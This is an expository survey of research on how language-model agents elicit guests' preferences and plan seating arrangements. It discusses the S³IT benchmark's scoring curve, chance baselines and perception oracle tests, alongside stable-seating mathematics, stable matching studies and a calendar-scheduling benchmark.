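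*Can LLMs Truly Embody Human Personality?* (Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) compared the same human disputes with new simulations by GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and found that personality also affected the models differently from people. More agreeable characters got worse deals in all three models. Among people, no personality trait predicted how good a deal they got, but more neurotic people were less likely to accept an offer. People also tended to begin by establishing the facts and make concessions later, whereas the models made proposals and concessions earlier and changed their approach less as the argument went on.

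The human sample was fairly small for this kind of analysis, which may have missed weak effects of personality among people. Still, the results give reason for caution about adding adjectives to simulated guests' profiles to make them more varied. An "agreeable" simulated guest may give way far more predictably than an agreeable person would, and an agent could learn to ask that guest for every concession.

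### From customers to relatives and colleagues

None of these experiments tested how people tell an organiser about a quarrel with a relative or colleague, which is what matters most for a seating plan. Zhou and colleagues warn that their results may not extend to open-ended social situations. The buyer-seller disputes are closer in subject, but the buyer and seller are strangers with no reason to expect to meet again. They also argue with each other, while Ruth would be describing her quarrel to the organiser.

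Some findings about simulated customers probably apply to S³IT. Two research groups found that simulated customers were about twice as polite as real ones, or more, and that their behaviour changed how often agents succeeded. S³IT similarly gives language models a written description of a person to play. It is reasonable to expect its guests to be more forthcoming and more alike than real guests, but this is an inference. The size of the effect, up to 14 points in τ-bench, depends on that benchmark's tasks and agent, so it can't be used to estimate how many points a seating agent would lose with real families.

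The gap may be larger with families and colleagues, who can have reasons to withhold information. A customer who wants a refund has good reason to give the order number, but Priya may not want an organiser to know about her dispute with Tom over a promotion, in case word gets back to their boss. Ruth may say she doesn't mind where she sits while hoping someone notices that she does. People may also disagree about whether they have quarrelled. A simulated person can mention a conflict listed in their profile without any social consequences.

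Avoiding conflicts is one of the things models do best in S³IT. Given these findings, that result shows only that an agent can act on quarrels that cooperative simulated guests tell it about. The benchmark doesn't test whether the agent could get real people to mention such quarrels.

### Why researchers still use simulated people

The strongest practical argument for simulation is scale. *GroupTravelBench* has 2,748 simulated travellers, each with their own preferences, and it ran each task three times for each of nine models. With real people, this would have required participants to join a group chat about 74,000 times in total. Simulations are also easy to repeat. For the four models whose results *GroupTravelBench* reports in detail, scores barely changed between the three runs. This consistency makes comparisons between models more reliable, although a simulator can be unrealistic in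 the same way every time.

Simulation also gives researchers a record of the right answers, which they can't easily get from real people. *GroupTravelBench* can report that an agent found 31% of a group's preferences because a table lists them all. Nobody has such a table for a real family, whose members may not know what they want until they see a plan. Researchers can also change one fact in a profile, such as whether Ruth has forgiven her son Daniel, and see whether the agent changes its plan, which they couldn't do with a real family.

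For these reasons, the critics still recommend using simulation. Zhou and colleagues recommend using it to compare many agents cheaply, then repeating a smaller set of easy and hard tasks with people and reporting whether the ranking stays the same. They also advise against simulators that reveal everything at once, a fault that *GroupTravelBench*'s rules already address. Seshadri and colleagues recommend using several simulators and checking the results with people from different backgrounds.

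A seating benchmark could follow this advice at modest cost by asking people to play some of the guests from the same profiles. If the profiles the agents produced became much less accurate, the simulated guests had been making the task too easy. Role-players would still have no real relationship to protect, so they would probably talk about a quarrel more freely than a real mother and son. To study people's reluctance to discuss a quarrel, researchers would need volunteers who know each other, such as colleagues planning a dinner, and would have to let each one tell the organisers in confidence whom they would rather not sit beside.

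## From stated wishes to an arrangement: search or social judgement

Once an agent has written down what the guests want, seating them is a mathematical problem. Berriaud, Constantinescu and Wattenhofer (2023), in *Stable Dinner Party Seating Arrangements*, define it for a single table. Each guest gives every other guest a number, and a higher number means a stronger wish to sit beside that person. A guest's *utility* is the sum of the numbers they gave to their two neighbours. If guest i gives guest j the number pᵢ(j), then

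Uᵢ = pᵢ(left neighbour) + pᵢ(right neighbour).

A guest *envies* another if swapping seats with that person would raise the first guest's utility. A seating is *envy-free* if nobody envies anybody, and *stable* if no two guests would both gain by swapping. Every envy-free seating is therefore stable, but a stable seating can still leave one guest envying another who would not gain from the swap.

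### A dinner for four with no stable seating

Some groups have no stable seating at all. In an example from Berriaud and colleagues, Alice and Bob have broken up. Bob wants to win Alice back and hopes to sit beside her, while Alice would prefer any of Bob's friends. The friends like Bob best, then each other, and Alice least. With two friends, here called Carl and Dana, the numbers might be:

| Guest | Number for Alice | Number for Bob | Number for Carl | Number for Dana |
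|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | – | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Bob | 1 | – | 0 | 0 |
| Carl | 0 | 2 | – | 1 |
| Dana | 0 | 2 | 1 | – |

At a round table for four, everyone sits beside two people and opposite the third. Only three seatings differ in who sits beside whom, one for each person who could sit opposite Alice.

Suppose Bob sits opposite Alice. Alice, Carl and Dana each have a utility of 2, and Bob has 0. If Bob and Carl swap, Bob rises to 1 because he is beside Alice, and Carl rises to 3 because he is between Bob and Dana. But Alice is now between Bob and Dana, and Dana is between Carl and Alice, so each has a utility of 1. If Alice and Dana swap, both rise to 2, and Alice is opposite Bob again. The only other seating, with Dana opposite Alice, is the same as the second with Carl and Dana exchanged, so in every seating some pair wants to swap.

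If the two guests in every pair gave each other the same number, the swaps would eventually end. Any swap that two guests both wanted would also raise the whole table's total, which can't rise forever.

The example also shows that "the best seating" can mean different things. *Seat Arrangement Problems under B-utility and W-utility* (Rodríguez, 2024) lists four possible goals: the highest total utility, the best result for the worst-off guest, an envy-free seating and a stable one. In Alice's case, the total is 6 in all three seatings, so they tie on the first goal. The second goal favours putting Alice beside Bob, which she wanted to avoid, because the lowest utility is then 1 instead of 0.

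Rodríguez also considers other ways to calculate utility. One counts only the favourite neighbour, since a guest may spend the dinner talking to that person and ignore the other. Someone seated between a close friend and an enemy then has a good evening, whereas the enemy may cancel out the friend if utility is a sum. Choosing the goal and the formula takes social judgement, but the rest is calculation. S³IT's agents hardly have to choose a goal, because every problem has a plan that meets every wish and so achieves all four goals at once.

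The calculation can still be hard. Berriaud and colleagues prove that deciding whether an envy-free seating exists is NP-hard, both at a round table and along one side of a panel, even if each guest either likes or doesn't like each of the others. For the round table, their proof turns a map of one-way roads into a guest list. Each town becomes three guests, x, y and z. Guest x likes only the y from the same town, y likes only that town's z, and z likes the x of every town that their own town has a road to. An envy-free seating then exists exactly when some route visits every town once and returns to the start, and checking for such a route is a classic NP-hard problem.

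Stable seatings are also hard to find in general. Ceylan, Chen and Roy had earlier proved this for round tables where guests can rate one another with four different numbers, but nobody had settled the simpler case where each guest either likes another or doesn't. In that case, six people always have a stable seating at a round table, but five or seven may have none. The problem is much easier if the guests fall into a fixed number of types, such as charmers and introverts, and everyone treats people of the same type alike. A program can then find an envy-free or stable seating, or show that none exists, in time that grows only moderately with the number of guests.

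### Seating software for weddings and offices

Hosts can get good seating plans without solving the hardest cases exactly. *Creating Seating Plans* (Lewis and Carroll, 2016) describes the program behind a free website for planning wedding tables. There are about 2.9 × 10³³ ways to divide 48 guests among six tables of eight, so the program can't try them all. The user first enters couples and families as groups that must stay together, and can then mark any two groups as "definitely apart", "rather apart" or "rather together".

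The program deals with the "definitely apart" pairs first. It starts with the groups that have the fewest tables available and puts each one at an allowed table with few other groups. If some groups that must be kept apart still share a table, it moves one group at a time and temporarily forbids each group to return to the table it has just left, which helps stop the search from repeating the same arrangements. If this also fails, it adds a table and tries again.

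The method then improves the plan by granting the milder wishes and evening out the numbers at each table, while keeping feuding groups apart. If a family moves from table 2 to table 5, any group at table 5 that must avoid them moves to table 2. Any group at table 2 that must avoid these newcomers then moves to table 5, and the moves continue until neither table has feuding groups.

Lewis and Carroll tested the program on weddings with 50 groups, or about 225 guests. Every run took less than five seconds on an ordinary desktop computer. They gave the same problems to a commercial solver, with a limit of ten minutes per problem. In the 119 cases where both found an acceptable plan, the program's plan was better in 94 and the solver's was better in six.

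None of this requires social understanding. The program treats a bitter divorce and a dispute over a parking space the same if the user marks both "definitely apart". The user has already made the social judgement by choosing that label. The designers made another judgement when they wrote the formula, which penalises a broken wish more heavily when the two groups are larger. This assumes that everyone in a family shares its likes and dislikes, so the teenage son of a family that is "rather apart" from the neighbours counts as disliking them.

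More recent programs handle other versions of the task. *Beyond Manual Planning* (Ipsen, Cashmore and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the bank J.P. Morgan that seats closely related teams near each other on an office floor plan. It uses integer programming, a standard method for problems made up of yes-or-no choices, such as whether a team gets a particular seat. *Designing Pairwise-Stable Agent Seating Arrangements* (2026) includes an algorithm that also designs the tables and uses as few of them as possible.

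### How S³IT's agents revise their plans

In S³IT, the language model has to do this search itself. It receives its own notes on the guests and the room, proposes a complete seating plan, and writes a report that marks each preference as met or unmet. The plan and report go back into the model's input for the next round, where it tries to fix the unmet preferences. The loop ends when the plan stops changing or the model reaches the round limit.

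All three models that Sun and colleagues tracked through this process improved on their first scores. Nothing the models had recorded about the guests or the room changed between rounds, so some of their errors were errors of search. The loop resembles the second stage of the wedding program, which also improves a complete plan in small steps. However, the wedding program calculates exactly how much better or worse each change makes the plan, while S³IT's agent relies on its own report. If the agent wrongly records that chair 4 faces the television, the report will mark Ruth's wish as met in every round, and further reflection will not correct the error.

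The three people who took the test also began with a plausible seating and adjusted it. Sun and colleagues observed that these participants seldom reconsidered their first choices and often got stuck as a result, whereas the agents were more persistent and explored more systematically. The people still scored far higher than the best model, so any advantage the agents gained from persistence didn't make up for their other weaknesses, especially in perceiving the room.

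### Pairing people from ranked lists

Studies of matching give a clearer view of search because researchers give the model everyone's preferences at the start. In the classic version, there are two groups of equal size, traditionally men and women, and each person ranks everyone in the other group. The task is to pair them off in a *stable* matching, which is one with no *blocking pairs*. A blocking pair is two people who would both prefer each other to their assigned partners. At a dinner table, stability instead depends on whether two guests would trade chairs.

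Unlike a stable seating, a stable matching always exists in this version, and a simple procedure published by Gale and Shapley in 1962 finds one:

1. Each unmatched man proposes to the highest-ranked woman who hasn't yet rejected him.
2. Each woman provisionally keeps the best proposal she has received and rejects the others.
3. The rejected men propose again, and the process stops when nobody is left to propose.

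The result is stable because a man who prefers another woman to his partner must already have proposed to her. She rejected him for someone she ranked higher, and any later switch she made was to a man she ranked higher still.

Hosseini, Khanna and Singh (2025), in *Matching Markets Meet LLMs*, tested seven language models on 300 such problems, with 10, 20 or 50 people on each side. They also asked the models simple questions about the rankings, such as who a person's fourth choice was. The best model, Gemini-2.5-Pro, answered 99.7% of these correctly but produced a stable matching in only 68.3% of the problems. QwQ-32B, a smaller model, scored 96.9% on the questions and 35.7% on the matchings. With 50 people on each side and random rankings, Gemini-2.5-Pro produced a stable matching 8% of the time, and the other six models never did.

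The failures had little to do with knowing the method, since spelling out Gale and Shapley's procedure in the prompt made no real difference. Replacing men and women with workers and tasks didn't help either. The models also had trouble repairing matchings. When Hosseini and colleagues gave them a large matching with exactly one blocking pair, the advanced models often returned one with several.

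The task is easier when everyone on one side ranks the other side in the same order. If all the women rank the men in the same order, there is only one stable matching, and the model can find it by letting the men choose in that order. DeepSeek-R1 did much better on such problems than on random ones. Similarly, if the guests at a real party agreed on whom they liked most, the arrangement could be easier to calculate without requiring any more insight into them.

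A newer model still made errors of this kind. In *From Preference to Reciprocity*, Fan, Nie and colleagues (2026) simulated a Chinese marriage market with 50 men and 50 women. They gave DeepSeek-V4-Pro everyone's complete rankings and asked for a matching in a single attempt. Over 50 runs, its matchings contained an average of 9.40 blocking pairs, though the number varied widely between runs. Gale and Shapley's procedure left none.

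Any matching of this size leaves out 2,450 possible couples, so 9.40 blocking pairs is a small share. But a long procedure gives a model many chances to make a mistake. Gale and Shapley's method took 873 proposals on average in this market. If a model handled each proposal correctly 99.67% of the time, Gemini-2.5-Pro's accuracy on the simple questions, it would get through all 873 without an error in only about 6% of runs. This is a rough illustration, because a real model's errors aren't independent and some do no harm.

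People in a matching with blocking pairs can like their partners as much, on average, as people in a stable one. On a 100-point scale of how much partners liked each other, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's matchings averaged 54.63 and the stable ones 54.87. Fan and colleagues also let simulated people meet up to 25 candidates at a time and propose to them without seeing the full rankings. The best version scored 56.01, although it left an average of 16.28 blocking pairs. Someone who cares most about average satisfaction might choose those matches, while someone who fears that couples will break up might prefer the stable ones.

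### Does repeated feedback help?

Scores on S³IT rose with reflection, but results on matching problems are less consistent. In *Reasoning with Preference Constraints*, Fauchard, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) created 369 problems that assign up to 20 students to colleges with limited places. The best answer had to respect each college's capacity, be stable and give every student the best college they could get in any stable matching. On the problems with five or ten students, models had up to five attempts, and after each one a program gave them feedback on which requirements they had failed.

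QwQ-32B found the best answer 83% of the time without feedback and 95% with it. With feedback, the share of Llama 70B's answers that respected the colleges' capacities rose from 63% to 85%, but only 11% of its answers were stable. Some results got worse between attempts. Fauchard and colleagues suspect that the models benefited mainly from having several tries rather than from learning what was wrong with the last one.

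The difference from S³IT may come partly from the scoring. A model can improve a seating plan one wish at a time, and S³IT gives partial credit for this. A matching must have no blocking pairs, so a model can remove most of them and still fail. Researchers could test whether reflection itself helps by comparing it with the same number of fresh attempts, from which the model picks the plan it rates best.

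Models also struggle with other kinds of assignment when they have to find the answer directly. *ConstraintBench* (2026) gave six leading models 200 practical planning tasks and checked the models' answers with a commercial solver. The best model produced a plan that obeyed all the rules in 65.0% of the tasks, and no model produced one that was also optimal in more than 30.5%. Assigning crews was the hardest of the ten task types, with only 0.8% of plans obeying the rules. The benchmark traces some failures to misunderstanding the rules, so even these results don't measure search alone.

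### Scheduling against a known optimum

*CalBench* (Zou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reintroduces conversation while keeping an exact standard of comparison. Five agents each manage one person's private calendar. They have to schedule five three-person meetings, one at a time, by sending messages and then separately entering each meeting in the same slot. Most calendars are nearly full, so an agent often has to move an errand, and some errands are more disruptive to move than others.

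Because the researchers can see every calendar, they can use a solver to calculate the least disruptive schedule. The benchmark also runs conventional programs that exchange fixed types of message instead of chatting. The table below covers the 45 tasks with varied costs. Excess cost is the disruption beyond the solver's best schedule, and for the language models it counts only the meetings they scheduled.

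| Scheduler | What it reveals to the others | Meetings scheduled | Excess cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMAP, a conventional program | The cost of every slot | 100% | 0.32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Whatever it chooses to say | 84.4% | 0.38 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Whatever it chooses to say | 77.0% | 0.24 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | Whatever it chooses to say | 76.8% | 1.49 |
| SD-MAP, a conventional program | Only its response to each proposed slot | 63.1% | 3.64 |

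IMAP asks each participant for a list of costs and picks the slot with the lowest total. It scheduled every meeting, using two messages for each, while the language models used more than three and failed to schedule at least 15% of their meetings. Llama 4 Maverick's lower excess cost is less impressive because it excludes the meetings the model failed to schedule. The language models did better than SD-MAP, which shares very little information. Much of the difficulty is therefore in getting the right information to the right agent rather than in choosing the slot afterwards.

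GPT-5.4 Mini's results support this. Zou and colleagues found that it proposed slots and reported its availability about as often as the other models, but mentioned its own costs or constraints at a rate of 6.3%, compared with 29.2% for the others. Its partners couldn't plan around costs it hadn't mentioned. Because the agents played in mixed groups, each model's score also depends partly on its partners.

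### Separating poor search from poor judgement

If an agent seats Ruth beside Daniel after they have quarrelled, it may never have learned about the quarrel, or it may have recorded it as trivial. Both are failures to find out or judge what people want. The agent may instead have understood the quarrel but lost track of it while filling 13 chairs, which is a failure of search. An agent can also fail in both ways at once, and the finished plan looks the same in every case.

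Researchers could separate these causes by running each dinner four times, with a correct description of the room throughout:

| Notes on the guests | Who finds the plan | What a low score would mean |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own | The agent | Poor notes, poor search or both |
| The agent's own | A solver | Poor notes |
| The true wishes | The agent | Poor search |
| The true wishes | A solver | A fault in the test |

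The oracle test by Sun and colleagues was the first of these runs. Adding the others would take little extra work, because researchers could reuse the agents' existing notes and the true wishes without repeating the conversations.

One plan from a solver wouldn't be enough to judge an agent's notes, because the plan could satisfy a missing wish by luck. Suppose the notes on Ruth's six-guest dinner include everything except her quarrel with her son Daniel. Of the 120 possible orders, 16 satisfy the other three conditions, and 12 of those 16 also keep Ruth and Daniel apart. A solver choosing at random among the 16 would therefore separate them 75% of the time. Researchers should average the score over all the plans that fit the notes equally well, and also compare the notes directly with the guests' true wishes.

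Giving the agent a solver as a tool makes the test slightly different, because the agent then has to turn its notes into exact instructions. This can also require judgement. If a guest wants to sit with "peers", for example, the agent has to decide which other guests count as peers before it can use the solver.

*Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (Hosseini, Khanna and Wang, 2026) offers the closest evidence on how this might turn out. The study let GPT-5.2, Gemini-2.5-Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and gpt-oss-120b write and run their own programs. On questions that the stated preferences could answer, this removed all the errors caused by long lists. On harder matching problems, it helped with small groups, where the programs could try every possibility. With 50 people on each side, the programs often ran out of time or wrongly reported that no solution existed,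 although efficient methods were available. Asking an agent to write its own solver therefore also tests its programming, so a ready-made solver would give a cleaner comparison.

Writing code didn't help the models with questions that the stated preferences couldn't answer. Suppose Lena ranks the other guests from first to fifth. Her ranking doesn't show whether she would rather sit between her first and fourth choices or between her second and third. In comparisons like this, all four models almost always assumed that the set containing the top-ranked item was preferred, even when it had only that item and the other set had 20. When they wrote programs, they built in the same assumption and got every one of these questions wrong. A solver given this assumption would seat Lena between her first and fourth choices whenever it could, when the agent should have asked her which pair she preferred.

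## How seating plans are scored and what the scores show

A program scores every seating plan in S³IT, without an LLM judge. For a wish about the room, the simulator takes measurements from the guest's chair. If Ruth wants to watch television, for example, it checks whether the screen is in her field of view. For a wish about company, a hand-written program checks who is sitting beside the guest. Conflicts also depend only on immediate neighbours. Wishes and conflicts get no partial credit, so a seat with a poor view of the screen scores the same as a seat with no view.

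The program then works out what share of the wishes in each category the plan meets, giving more weight to stronger wishes. Suppose strong, medium and low wishes have weights of 3, 2 and 1. At Ruth's six-guest dinner, the wishes about company might be Omar's strong wish to sit with Daniel and Lena's medium wish to sit beside a gardener. A plan that meets Omar's wish but not Lena's scores 3/5, or 60%, for company.

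Sun and colleagues don't use this share directly as the score. They first put it through a curve, where x is the share met:

F(x) = −10.87x⁵ + 21.99x⁴ − 12.65x³ + 2.568x² − 0.045x

| Share of the category met | Credit earned |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.02 |
| 40% | 0.03 |
| 50% | 0.07 |
| 60% | 0.17 |
| 70% | 0.34 |
| 80% | 0.58 |
| 90% | 0.83 |
| 100% | 0.99 |

The plan that pleases only Omar therefore earns 0.17 for company, and a plan that pleases only Lena earns 0.03. Improving from 20% to 40% adds almost nothing, while improving from 80% to 90% adds 0.25. Sun and colleagues thought that giving credit only for a perfect category was too harsh, but they still wanted to penalise plans that met only a small part of one. They based the curve on "empirical observation" and accept that it may be subjective.

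The score for the whole dinner is an average of these credits, with each category weighted by the total weight of its wishes. Suppose the wishes about the room have a total weight of 9 and the two quarrels a total weight of 6, and the plan that pleases Omar but not Lena handles all of these correctly. The plan meets 90% of the guests' wishes by weight, but it scores only about 79 out of 100 because failing to meet Lena's one medium wish lowers the score by 21 points.

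The curve can't change how models rank on one category at one dinner, but it can change how they rank on an average over several. Sun and colleagues argue that it can't affect rankings because it is the same for every category. But suppose one agent meets 70% of the wishes about company at each of two similar dinners, and another meets all of them at one dinner and 30% at the other. The second agent meets fewer wishes in total, but its average credit is 0.51, compared with 0.34 for the first. The curve gives higher scores to agents that do some dinners very well and others badly. A host might agree with that preference, but it is a judgement about what makes a good party, and a different curve could produce a different ranking. The score also counts wishes rather than guests, so it doesn't show whether most of the unmet wishes were one person's.

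### What a random plan would score

Sun and colleagues don't give a chance baseline, but one can be calculated from the table sizes and the rule about neighbours alone. At a round table with n seats, two of the other n − 1 seats are next to any given guest, so a random plan puts a particular person beside that guest with probability 2/(n − 1).

With random seating at Ruth's six-guest dinner, Omar has a 40% chance of sitting beside Daniel, and a quarrelling pair has a 60% chance of being kept apart. At any table with more than five seats, an agent that knows nothing about the guests is more likely to separate a quarrelling pair than to seat a guest beside a particular neighbour they wanted.

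Many wishes in S³IT are less specific than this. A guest who wants to sit with a classmate may have two classmates at the dinner. If one suitable neighbour is enough, a random plan for six people meets the wish 70% of the time. The table below gives the chances for each of S³IT's five rooms, assuming guests fill every chair. The last column gives the average conflict score, after the curve, for a dinner with two equally strong quarrels among four different people.

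| Chairs | Beside one particular person | Beside at least one of two suitable people | Average conflict score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 67% | 100% | 33 |
| 5 | 50% | 83% | 36 |
| 6 | 40% | 70% | 43 |
| 10 | 22% | 42% | 63 |
| 13 | 17% | 32% | 71 |
| Average of the five rooms | 39% | 65% | 49 |

Without the curve, the average conflict score would be 61. The true baseline depends on how many problems use each room and how many quarrels each problem has, so these figures are only a rough guide. Wishes about the room have no simple baseline, because the chance of meeting them depends on the room's layout, such as how many chairs face the television or are near the kitchen.

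### Scores for ten models

Sun and colleagues tested ten models on 70 problems, one from each difficulty level.

| Model | Wishes about the room | Wishes about company | Conflicts | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 16.7 | 34.7 | 45.8 | 19.3 |
| Claude-4.5 | 19.1 | 37.6 | 46.0 | 23.1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 22.8 | 39.3 | 42.5 | 26.8 |
| GPT-4o | 24.6 | 43.0 | 51.7 | 28.2 |
| Doubao-1.5 | 24.6 | 43.0 | 62.5 | 28.3 |
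| GPT-4.1 | 23.3 | 43.2 | 55.4 | 29.3 |
| o4-mini | 29.0 | 54.5 | 89.5 | 41.4 |
| GPT-5 | 29.0 | 56.9 | 86.1 | 42.7 |
| o3 | 32.9 | 53.8 | 89.0 | 43.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40.6 | 56.2 | 85.7 | 47.8 |

Every model's overall score is closer to its score for the room than to either of its other two category scores. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro's three category scores have a simple average of 60.8, but its overall score is 47.8. The overall score therefore seems to depend more on whether people got the right chairs than the right neighbours. The two middle columns are a better measure of how well a model handles relationships.

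On conflicts, six models scored between 42.5 and 62.5, and the other four scored between 85.7 and 89.5. Sun and colleagues don't make clear whether the curve has already been applied to these category scores. A random plan would score roughly 49 with the curve and 61 without it. Either way, most of the six weaker models separated quarrelling guests about as well as a random plan would, or worse.

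In S³IT, the people who may have quarrelled are family members or colleagues, so a model that tends to seat them together can do worse than chance.

The four models with high conflict scores are all reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. This suggests that being able to check a plan against a list of conflicts matters a lot, although these models may also be better at questioning guests or working out which chairs are next to each other.

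Small differences in the overall scores mean little. GPT-5, o3 and o4-mini are within 2 points of one another, but if a model's score typically varied by 25 points from one problem to the next, its average over 70 problems would have a standard error of about 3 points.

### Classmates, peers and shared topics

Sun and colleagues also score the three types of wish about seating companions separately. All ten models did worse on groups, such as "peers", than on relationships or topics. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 78.7 on relationships, 63.7 on topics and 57.8 on groups.

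Sun and colleagues explain this by the number of steps involved. The agent can find Tom a classmate by searching its notes for the word "classmate", but to find him a "highly-educated group", it has to decide what counts as highly educated, check every guest and list those who qualify. The researchers conclude that models are good at matching information but struggle with reasoning that takes several steps.

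The differences between models partly support this. Relationship scores rise by 41 points from GPT-4o-mini to Gemini 2.5 Pro, while group scores rise by only 23. But group scores could also be low because the marking program has one fixed definition of "peers", which the agent has to guess. If the program goes by age and the agent goes by occupation, the agent can reason well and still lose marks. Researchers could separate the two explanations by telling the agent how the program defines each group. If the group scores remained low, the difficulty would be in the reasoning.

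The chance baseline could also differ between the three types, since a dinner may have one classmate but four peers. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score for company as a whole, 56.2, is lower than its score for each of the three types. A weighted average can't be lower than every number in it, so the two sets of scores must have been calculated differently. Comparing models on the same type of wish is therefore safer than comparing these scores with those in the main table.

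### Three people and ten dinners

Seating all 70 dinners would have taken a person more than 20 hours, so Sun and colleagues chose ten with a similar mix of rooms, wishes and conflicts. Three people each completed the ten, taking 165 minutes on average, or about a quarter of an hour per dinner.

| | Wishes about the room | Wishes about company | Conflicts | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 90.6 | 77.9 | 89.8 | 84.7 |
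| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.3 | 51.0 | 89.3 | 41.4 |

The large difference on wishes about the room is unlikely to be due to chance. The near-tie on conflicts is harder to interpret, because a random plan already does fairly well in this category and ten dinners contain few quarrels. One more mistake by either side could have changed the result by several points. Sun and colleagues describe the best models as near human level on conflicts, which is fair for this test, but people have less room to do better in this category than in any other. They also warn that the scores of the three participants, who were experts, may not represent other people.

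People found wishes about company harder to satisfy than wishes about the room, even though they could see the room well. This may be because wishes about company make the best plan harder to search for, so a person or model could score lower on them despite understanding them perfectly. Whether Ruth can see the television depends only on her own chair. If every wish were like this, a standard method could quickly find the best plan for any number of people. But whether Omar sits beside Daniel depends on two chairs, and moving Daniel to please Omar may take him away from someone else who wanted his company.

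Another of S³IT's measures, the *prioritisation gap*, is also easy to misunderstand. It is the percentage of high-strength wishes that the agent meets minus the percentage of low-strength wishes it meets. An agent that meets 70% of the strong wishes and 55% of the weak ones has a gap of 15 points. On the same 70 problems, GPT-5 had the largest gap, 15.4 points, and GPT-4o-mini had the smallest, 1.6. Sun and colleagues take the positive gaps as evidence that models can tell strong preferences from weak ones. *TongSIM* attributes GPT-5's result to its adaptive reasoning.

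The people had a gap of only 1.7, almost the same as GPT-4o-mini. Sun and colleagues attribute the people's small gap to their trying to satisfy everybody. A perfect plan, which always exists in S³IT, has a gap of zero because it meets every wish, but a very poor plan may also have a gap near zero because it misses strong and weak wishes alike. Comparing two agents' gaps is therefore informative only when the agents meet similar numbers of wishes overall.

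### When the agent knows the room

In the oracle test, Sun and colleagues gave three of the models a correct description of the room and ran all 70 problems again. Each cell in the table below gives the original score and then the score with the correct description.

| Model | Wishes about the room | Wishes about company | Conflicts | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao-1.5 | 24.6 → 86.1 | 43.0 → 61.2 | 62.5 → 87.1 | 28.3 → 75.5 |
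| o3 | 32.9 → 80.1 | 53.8 → 75.0 | 89.0 → 94.4 | 43.1 → 79.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40.6 → 78.5 | 56.2 → 66.7 | 85.7 → 91.4 | 47.8 → 74.8 |

Sun and colleagues conclude that the agents are limited mainly by difficulty understanding a three-dimensional space from images, rather than by their reasoning. TongSIM, from the same team, calls spatial intelligence the "cornerstone" of this kind of social reasoning.

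The results strongly support this view. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest of the three models when they had to explore the room themselves, and lowest when they didn't have to. Its lead therefore came from seeing the room better, and readers can learn little from the main S³IT ranking about which model is best at arranging people.

Doubao-1.5's conflict score also rose from about chance to 87.1. Nothing about the guests had changed, so the model must usually have identified the quarrels in the first run. It probably kept seating quarrelling guests together because it couldn't work out which chairs were next to each other. The same may be true of other models with conflict scores near chance.

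But perception errors don't explain all the lost points. When the models were given a correct description of the room and no longer had to look at it, wishes about company became the lowest-scoring of the three categories for all three models. Even o3, the best of them, fell 25 points short of full marks in that category. The models also fell 14 to 22 points short on wishes about the room itself.

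The overall scores give a rough idea of how much perception matters. With the correct description, Doubao-1.5 and o3 recovered about two thirds of the points they had lost, but Gemini 2.5 Pro recovered only half. Perception may still be the largest single problem, but the oracle test can't establish this without similar runs that give the agent the guests' true wishes or a solver. An agent may have to fix two errors to gain some points, for example if it has misheard Ruth's wish and misplaced the television.

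### Seeing the room and knowing where to look

S³IT's oracle test gives the agent a correct description of the room, so the agent doesn't have to interpret images or explore. An agent that does explore starts with an image of the layout, chooses where to look from next, adds what it sees to its notes and decides when it has seen enough. It may fail because it misreads an image or because it never looks at the right part of the room.

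*ESI-Bench* (Hong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) separates these two causes. It has 3,081 questions about simulated rooms, such as whether an object is inside a glass or whether two objects are touching. The agent can take up to 30 steps to move around and handle objects before it answers. In an oracle version, it instead receives the views from an ideal sequence of steps.

| Question type | GPT-5, exploring | GPT-5, ideal views | People, exploring |
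|---|---|---|---|
| What a rigid container holds | 42.5% | 95.0% | 92.5% |
| Whether objects are touching | 64.2% | 90.0% | 88.3% |
| The geometric arrangement of objects | 26.0% | 26.0% | 74.3% |

For the first two types of question, GPT-5 could usually interpret the right views when given them but didn't find them on its own. Hong and colleagues found that models tended to answer too early and very confidently, and often looked for views that supported their first guess. People were more likely to look for views that could prove them wrong. More images alone didn't solve the problem. On the container questions, GPT-5 scored 42.5% both with 30 views from a random route and with its own exploration.

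The third type includes questions such as whether three objects form an equilateral triangle. Ideal views didn't help GPT-5 at all on this type, which shows a limit in perception. A seating agent needs both kinds of ability, because it has to find a position from which it can see the whole table and then work out which chairs are next to each other.

If S³IT's agents fail in the same way, some of what Sun and colleagues call a lack of spatial understanding is the result of too little exploration or careless exploration. They could check this with an intermediate test that gave the agent a few well-chosen photographs of the room instead of a written description. A high score would suggest that the problem had been choosing where to look. ESI-Bench alone can't settle this, because Hong and colleagues chose questions that need exploration, and many require the agent to pick things up as well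 as look at them.

Another TongSIM benchmark also suggests that poor perception doesn't explain every spatial failure, since models can be told where objects are and still fail to work out where they should go. It sets eight household tasks, such as building with blocks, solving a jigsaw and setting a table, and gives the agents both images and a written list of objects with their positions. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 24.5 out of 100, with 10.0 for the blocks and 5.1 for the jigsaw.

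### Seating puzzles with nothing to see

Some seating tests use only text. *Residual Drift Dominates Contradiction in Multi-Turn Constraint Reasoning* (Kawada, 2026) describes puzzles in which six to eight people sit at a round or rectangular table. The user adds one to three rules each turn, such as that two people must sit apart, and the model has to give a complete plan after every turn. By the last turn there are about 11 rules on average. The benchmark also includes scheduling problems and logic puzzles of a similar length.

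Seating was the hardest of the three for all four models tested. In the best set-up, a program checked each answer and allowed the model up to two retries.

| Model | Scheduling | Logic puzzles | Seating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 34.7% | 43.1% | 12.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 55.7% | 43.9% | 14.8% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 85.7% | 81.4% | 38.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 87.2% | 64.2% | 36.3% |

Kawada also examined the errors that remained after the retries. In at least 98% of them, the system's running list of rules was consistent, but the model's answer broke a rule on it. Checking an agent's notes would miss a comparable error in S³IT, such as recording Ruth's quarrel with Daniel and still seating them together.

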